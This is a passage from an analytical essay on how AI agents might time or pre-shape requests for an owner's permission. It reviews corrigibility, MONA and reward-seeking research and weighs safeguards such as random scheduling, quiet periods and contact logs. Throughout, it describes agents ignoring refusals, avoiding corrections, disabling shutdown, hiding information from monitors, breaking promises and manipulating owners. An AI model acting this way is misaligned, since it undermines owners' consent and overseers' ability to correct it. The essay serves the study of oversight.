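A simple reward shows how far a purely counterfactual agent could depart from consent. Suppose it earns 1 for carrying out a plan that the owner would have approved under the default, loses 1 for a plan the owner would have refused, and gets nothing for dropping a plan. If the chance of a default yes is q, carrying out the plan is worth

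q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

For the payment service, q is 0.45 and the value is −0.1, so the agent drops the plan. If answers on different days are independent, it drops the plan even after the owner approves it on a good day. For a plan with q = 0.6, the value is 0.2, so the agent goes ahead without asking. It would go ahead even if the owner had already refused, because the owner's real answer no longer affects its reward.

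The firm could have the payment system block any action without a real yes, but this would again let the agent gain by timing its request. Suppose the owner approves the second plan with probability 0.95 on good days and 0.45 on others, which again averages 0.6. The agent now needs a real yes to collect its 0.2, so waiting for a good day instead of asking on a random one raises its expected gain from 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

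The conflict disappears if the real request follows the default. A scheduler would put every plan to the owner on a random day, and the owner's answer would be both the permission and the answer that counts. This combines a random schedule with the ask-regardless rule. So for permission, as opposed to learning a goal, the counterfactual remedy still needs rules about asking to keep the owner's consent real.

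### Changing the goal later

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, because the agent can then influence the modifications. To avoid this, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But an owner who becomes more cautious, sells the firm or notices a mistake will want to change the learning process.

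Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default. Suppose the accounts agent's work uncovers a security flaw in the payment service, so the owner refuses the move. Under the default, nobody would have found the flaw and the owner might have said yes, so the agent could disregard the best-informed answer it gets. Such an agent also has a reason to find out what people would have said, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might press them for answers.

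They compare this with an agent that judges future events by its present reward function and plans as if that function will never change. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds, but an error rewards it for rocks until it passes a user who corrects the error. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would change its own settings so that it was rewarded for both rocks and diamonds. An agent that used its present reward function but anticipated the correction would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that planned as if its reward function would never change would have no reason to avoid the user, so it would end up collecting diamonds. These results come from analysing the best policy for each design, and they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

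Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two designs. The agent would learn from counterfactual answers but ignore the possibility of people changing the learning process. It would then have no reason to resist if the owner replaced the counterfactual rule with direct instructions.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to make almost any goal open to correction. The AI gets an option to refuse changes at no cost, which makes any costly way of preventing them pointless. The designers then score each action as if the AI had refused changes, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts them:

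reward = value of the action if the AI refuses changes + δ if it accepts them.

The AI receives this reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, so it does best by choosing the action it would have chosen anyway and accepting the change. In one of Hudson's examples, an agent has to cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down. An agent that can't refuse makes a detour to disable the request, and one rewarded for shutting down tries to trigger it. An agent with the transformed goal walks straight to its target and obeys any request. The method worked in grid experiments, and a version that changed only the prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

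A developer could apply the same idea to permission by scoring each plan as if a refusal couldn't stop it, with a small bonus for obeying a refusal. The agent would then gain nothing extra from a yes, so it wouldn't benefit from waiting for a day when the owner is more likely to agree. It would also have no reason to favor plans the owner is likely to approve, so its original goal would already have to reflect the owner's wishes. Hudson's experiments tested shutdown and monitoring, not how an agent times a request for permission.

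### Whether anyone can assume indifference to approval

These designs assume that developers can write down what an agent pursues, which the developers of today's language models mostly can't do. They reward outputs that people or automated graders score highly, and the model may learn the intended goal or something else that earns the same scores.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved when the model encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behavior, while it behaved properly with the rest. These users were easier to spot because the researchers had written hints of gullibility into their descriptions. Adding safety training or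 filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, bears more directly on indifference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether a model follows its developers' intentions or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The model's behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

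They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. At an early stage, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

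Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the later stages sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers don't know why the rise was clear on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

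The study is a reason not to assume that a model will be indifferent to approval just because its developers intended it to be. If a developer's grader rewarded approvals, a model with the tendency seen in the study would have a reason to seek them on good days. But the study isn't evidence that released models time their requests, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and an owner who answers requests is not a training grader.

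The tendency may also be hard to train away. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that correctly predicts what its grader will score highly earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If the developer rewarded the accounts agent for asking at random times, such a model would do so wherever it expected grading. Random timing in those tests wouldn't show how it times requests when it doesn't expect grading.

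### Training that weakens the incentive

Some recent methods try to keep models from learning to steer their own feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change which rewards can reinforce an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later, so it can teach an agent to prepare a favorable evaluation several steps ahead. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be:

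reward for this step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An AI that waits for a good day to ask holds back now to get a yes later. Under MONA, that later yes can't reinforce the waiting, so the AI is rewarded for waiting only if the overseer approves of it at the time.

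In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the correct decision, so using it increased the model's reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, where a monitor missed it. It did not learn this with MONA, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based the overseer's approval on simulated outcomes. An overseer of the accounts agent would therefore have to judge a delay without knowing whether the request was then approved.

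MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that takes a single step, which may include sending a request to the most lenient manager. The agent also still has an incentive to influence whoever approves the current step. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

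Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much MONA's results depend on the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a grid task, an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA and a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the agent still didn't cheat, but in the best run it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Much of the shortfall may come from too little training, since Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original.

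In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use a model's sensitivity to evaluation instead of trying to remove it. They tell the model during training how reliable each piece of feedback is, then tell it in deployment that a highly reliable monitor is watching. In two settings where flawed feedback rewarded bias or agreement with the user, this worked better than training on the feedback directly. A developer could similarly label a hurried yes as weak feedback and a considered one as strong. But the agent's good behavior would then depend on what it believes about its monitor, much as the late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

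## Whether controlling the moment only moves the influence earlier

An agent that gained nothing from approval would have no reason to time its requests or to prepare the owner for them. Developers can't yet build such an agent reliably, so firms still need rules about how agents ask for approval. The main objection to these rules is that they only move the agent's influence earlier. If the accounts agent can't choose the day of its request, it can spend the preceding weeks persuading the owner that the new payment service is a good idea, so that the day no longer matters.

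Defenders of the rules can answer that choosing when to ask is the easier abuse, because it takes only a forecast and some patience and leaves no trace in an ordinary log. A rule that pushed an agent from timing to persuasion would at least make its influence easier to find, since persuasion requires messages that an auditor can read.

Critics can reply that the tests for selective asking do not detect persuasion. An owner whom the agent has persuaded to favor the payment service says yes more often on every day, so approval rates rise for both agent-timed and randomly timed requests, and no gap appears. If the owner sees the request again at a quiet time, they will probably approve it again, because they still believe what the agent told them.

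How much the rules achieve therefore depends largely on how long prior influence lasts and how much effort it takes.

### How long the influence has to last

Suppose one effort by the agent makes each of the next L days a good day. If the agent knows the date of the request, it makes the effort just beforehand, and the owner says yes with probability 0.8. If a scheduler secretly draws the date from the next T days, one effort has about an L/T chance of covering it, which is 10% when L is 3 and T is 30. Once L reaches T, a single early effort always covers the date.

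The table applies this to a random date within 30 days. On days the effort doesn't cover, the chance of a yes is the usual 45%.

| How long the influence lasts | Chance that one effort covers the date | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 46.2% |
| 3 days | 10% | 48.5% |
| 10 days | 33% | 56.7% |
| 20 days | 67% | 68.3% |
| 30 days or more | 100% | 80% |

A random date protects the owner well against a single piece of pleasant news, because the resulting good mood may be gone by the next morning. It gives little protection against a changed belief, which can last for weeks.

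The agent can also repeat its attempts to influence the answer. A random date discourages this only if each attempt takes enough effort, and writing another message takes an AI system almost none. An attempt raises the chance of a yes by 0.35 if its influence is still active on the date. If a yes is worth 1 to the agent and the influence lasts three days, an attempt is worth 0.35 before a known date but only 0.035 when the date is random. An agent that counts the effort of each attempt as a loss of less than 0.035 will make one every three days, and ten attempts bring the chance of a yes back to 80%.

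### Governments that wait for good times or try to create them

Governments can similarly call an election when the economy is doing well, or try to improve the economy before a date they can't move. Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle After 25 Years*, credits William Nordhaus with the pioneering formal model of the second strategy, published in 1975. In that model, the government lowers unemployment before the vote, and the resulting inflation arrives afterwards. Nordhaus (1989) later traced the theory to the obvious fact that voters care about the economy while politicians care about power. In a review of the field, Dubois describes an earlier study, published by Åkerman in 1947, that linked American economic cycles between 1830 and 1945 to the four-year presidential term but didn't explain the link.

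Kayser (2005), in *Who Surfs, Who Manipulates?*, models both strategies together. "Surfing" means calling an election in good times, and "manipulation" means intervening in the economy to win votes. The model predicts less economic distortion where governments can choose the election date than where dates are fixed. This fits the displacement argument, in which fixing the moment leads to more influence beforehand. The model also predicts more manipulation when terms are longer and office is more valuable, which suggests that an agent would do more to prepare the owner for a request that matters more to the agent.

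*Opportunistic election timing, a complement or substitute for economic manipulation?* supports the main prediction with data from 20 parliamentary democracies, finding that leaders who can time elections are significantly less likely to manipulate the economy. Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, found a similar pattern in quarterly figures from 2000 to 2024. Governments raised spending around regular elections but not early ones. Some of the increases, particularly in public investment, began before the election year, when a government with a fixed date already knows when the election will be.

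*Do Elections Affect the Composition of Fiscal Policy?* (Katsimi and Sarantides, 2010) examined 125 elections in 19 wealthy democracies between 1972 and 1999, 64 of them on predetermined dates. Governments cut direct taxes, such as income tax, and public investment only before those 64 elections, and they did so close to the vote. The study found weaker evidence of larger deficits before the other elections. Some governments may therefore have both timed the election and used the budget to influence voters, by calling an election when tax revenue was high and then spending some of it.

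Comparisons between regular and early elections can't fully separate displacement from lack of notice. Some early elections follow the collapse of a government, which leaves ministers little time to prepare a popular budget. These ministers may have spent no more than usual because they lacked time, rather than because they had already benefited from the election date.

Whatever its cause, the average effect of elections on budgets is small. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies using partial correlations. These run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors. The average was about 0.05 between elections and spending, and −0.11 between elections and the budget balance. By a common convention, a correlation below 0.10 in either direction is small and 0.25 is moderate.

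The same analysis gives only mixed support to displacement. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the estimated rise in spending was slightly smaller for predetermined elections, by about 0.03, which is the opposite of what displacement predicts. The estimated fall in revenue was smaller for early elections, by about 0.04, which fits the prediction. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, reviewed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little systematic evidence that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation.

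Manipulation also seems to win fewer votes than good timing. Klomp and de Haan, in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, studied 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005. Elections hardly affected the budget in most of them, and in the rest, election-year policies increased support for the government fairly little. Schleiter and Tavits put the gain from choosing the date at up to 5 percentage points. Canadian evidence also counts against complete displacement. Stephen White and Christopher Alcantara, quoted in Oxford University Press' *What Happened to Fixed Date Elections*, concluded that partially fixed dates had constrained provincial governments and eliminated an advantage they once had. The advantage would have remained if those governments had fully made up for the loss by other means.

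Defenders of fixed dates can therefore point out that governments lost a strong method and turned, at most, to a weaker one. But changing an economy takes months and a great deal of public money, while an AI agent can try to change one person's mind in an afternoon. The elections suggest that askers may switch methods, but we can't tell from them whether an AI's new method would also be weaker.

### How strongly AI conversations persuade, and for how long

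Experiments on political opinions show that conversational AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first two, AI moved opinion by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses, moved it by about 8 points, or 10 after coaching. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

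The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, in most cases after about ten, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

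An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in three experiments, with conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A follow-up to the first experiment found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month.

Together, these results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and more slowly later. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the later study still found about 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

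We can use the one-month figures to estimate L. Suppose the effect fades at a constant rate until a share r is left after 30 days. Its average strength over those days, as a share of its initial strength, is

(1 − r) / ln(1/r),

which is 63% when r is 0.36 and 67% when r is 0.42. In the simple model, this corresponds to influence that lasts 19 or 20 days out of 30. A random date within the month would therefore remove only about a third of what the agent gains from one conversation at the start. A random date within a single week would remove about a tenth. If most of the fading happens in the first few days, a random date would protect the owner better, although more than a third of the effect would remain at the end of the month.

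### From opinions to a request for permission

Giving permission is an action, and changing someone's opinion doesn't always lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

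If a conversation had the same effect on the owner of the small firm, the chance of a yes would rise from 45% to between 58% and 65%. An agent that picks good days to ask with 80% accuracy gets a yes 62% of the time. The 62% comes from an invented example, so the similarity is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to assume that choosing the moment is a much larger abuse than influencing the owner beforehand.

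In the petition experiments, AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the cause, but it increased signatures mainly among those who already did. It may likewise be easier to get permission from an owner who likes the payment service but keeps putting off the decision than from one who opposes it.

In other respects, the experiments are a poor match for this case. Signing a petition takes little effort, whereas moving a firm's accounts can be expensive, and an owner knows more about their own business than most people know about a policy proposal. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, so they gave it more attention than a busy owner might. But they usually talked to it for only a few minutes, while an accounts agent can return to a subject every day and the owner may have learned to trust it. In the 2025 experiments, giving the AI information about the person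 added less than half a point to its effect on average, but an assistant learns far more than that about an owner in months of work.

There is also little evidence on how long an effect on actions lasts. In the fourth experiment with human experts, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new donation decision and detected no effect from either. How long the effect lasts matters less when the agent is asking for permission, because the influence only has to last until the owner answers. After that, the firm may find the move hard to reverse, even if the owner's enthusiasm fades.

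### What the safeguards do about earlier influence

Under a fixed schedule, the agent can still influence the owner before a request, and it knows when to do so. A random schedule limits only influence that fades quickly compared with the range of possible dates. A bar on repeat requests stops the agent from wearing the owner down by asking repeatedly, but leaves it months to prepare the owner for the next request.

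A third-party asker keeps the agent's persuasion out of the request itself, but the agent can still mention the payment service while discussing other work with the owner. An ask-regardless rule doesn't restrict this influence either, and may give the agent more reason to use it, because the agent has to ask about plans it expects the owner to refuse. If the rule also sets a deadline for submitting each plan, the agent can't hold a plan back until the owner has changed their mind.

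Disclosed forecasts can help an auditor detect earlier influence. If the agent files a forecast every day, and its average forecast for the payment service rises from 45% to 60% after a week of messages, the auditor knows which messages to read. The auditor can't tell from the rise alone whether the agent manipulated the owner or gave them useful information.

If the agent gained nothing from a yes, it would have less reason to ask selectively or to influence the owner beforehand. Under MONA, for example, a later yes can't reinforce the preparation that led to it. Designers who use a counterfactual default would have to define it as what the owner would have said if the agent had never raised the subject. Otherwise, the agent could still gain by changing the default answer.

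### Quiet periods

A quiet period bars the agent from raising a subject with the owner for a set time before a request about it. No known study has tested this with AI agents, but the persuasion experiments suggest roughly how long the period would have to be. If the effect of a conversation fades at the constant rate assumed above, a week of silence would remove about a fifth of it and a month about 60%. Even after ten months, a small part might remain.

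If a quiet period starts only when the agent submits its plan, the agent can persuade the owner first and submit afterwards. The firm could instead start the quiet period at the event that prompts the request, such as a supplier sending an offer, but an agent that foresees the offer can still start persuading the owner before it arrives. And if the quiet period always starts a fixed number of days before the request, the agent can work out when the owner will decide.

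The ban would greatly restrict an assistant in daily use. The accounts agent has to report on payments every day. Complete silence would stop its work, so the ban can cover only the subject of the request. If the agent makes one request a week and each needs a month of silence, about four subjects will be off limits at any time. The boundaries of a subject are also hard to draw, because even a routine report that the current payment service failed again is an argument for replacing it.

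The owner should get urgent information immediately, such as a security flaw the agent discovers in the new service. A separate program could pass it on in a standard form, and the owner should remain free to ask questions. Even with these exceptions, a month of silence suits only a few large decisions.

Limiting the length of the agent's messages would interfere less with its work. In the experiments with human experts, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it made about 12, and its effect on opinions fell by about 4 points, to the level of the coached debaters. A length limit might do less to protect permission decisions, because presenting information about the issue won the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in the petition experiments, though it still raised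 signing by 16 points.

### A log of earlier contacts

A contact log leaves the agent free to talk but lets someone check what it said. A separate system would record each message, its time, its subject and whether the agent or the owner started the exchange. When a request arrives, an auditor could review the previous months' entries. If the agent had mentioned the payment service twice a month, then twice a day once it had a plan to propose, the auditor would have reason to read those messages closely.

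The auditor should also check whether the claims in them were true, because the owner may not notice if they weren't. In the experiments with human experts, the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

A busy agent sending 40 messages a day would send 10,000 in a working year of 250 days, too many for a person to read. A program could pick out those that bear on later requests, but the agent might learn which wording the program misses. The log would also contain the owner's questions and worries, which would help anyone who wanted to persuade the owner. The firm should restrict access to the log and delete old entries, but keep them long enough for the auditor to trace a slow campaign of influence.

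A log of messages doesn't show what the agent leaves out. The agent could report every failure of the current service and never mention those of the new one, so that each message was accurate but the overall picture was false. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the messages with the information the agent had at the time. The agent might also influence the owner through colleagues, so the log should cover its contacts with them.

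Unlike a quiet period, a log doesn't prevent influence before the decision. It can still help the owner before they decide if the third-party asker attaches a short summary to the request, such as "the agent has raised this subject 14 times in the past month". The summary is quick to read, but it could make an owner suspicious of an agent that was only answering their questions, so the summary should count those answers separately.

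### An experiment on displacement

Researchers could test displacement directly by training an assistant to obtain approval for small, reversible decisions and giving it to people for several months. Participants would have to consent in advance to the possibility that the assistant would try to influence them. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups.

| | The agent may discuss the plan beforehand | Only a separate program may send facts about the plan |
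|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the day | A | B |
| The day is random | C | D |

If the letters stand for approval rates, B − D is the gain from timing alone, and C − D is the gain from prior influence when the agent can't choose the day. A − C is how much random timing reduces approvals when the agent is free to persuade. If A and C were almost equal while B was well above D, the critics would be right that persuasion can make up for the loss of timing. If C was close to D, the agent would have found no effective replacement for timing.

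The researchers should also count the agent's attempts at persuasion. Displacement means that the agent tries harder in group C than in group A. If it tries equally hard in both, the rule hasn't moved the influence earlier, because the agent was already preparing people when it could choose the day. Adding a fifth group with known dates, and drawing the random dates from periods of different lengths, would test the L/T model.

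By the formula used for the test of selective asking, the study would need about 385 decisions in each group to detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 50%. It would need more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A month later, participants could review their approvals with a neutral account of each plan and a list of what the agent had told them. If people in group C withdrew many more approvals than those in group D, much of the agent's gain would have come from influence that participants didn't endorse once they knew about it.
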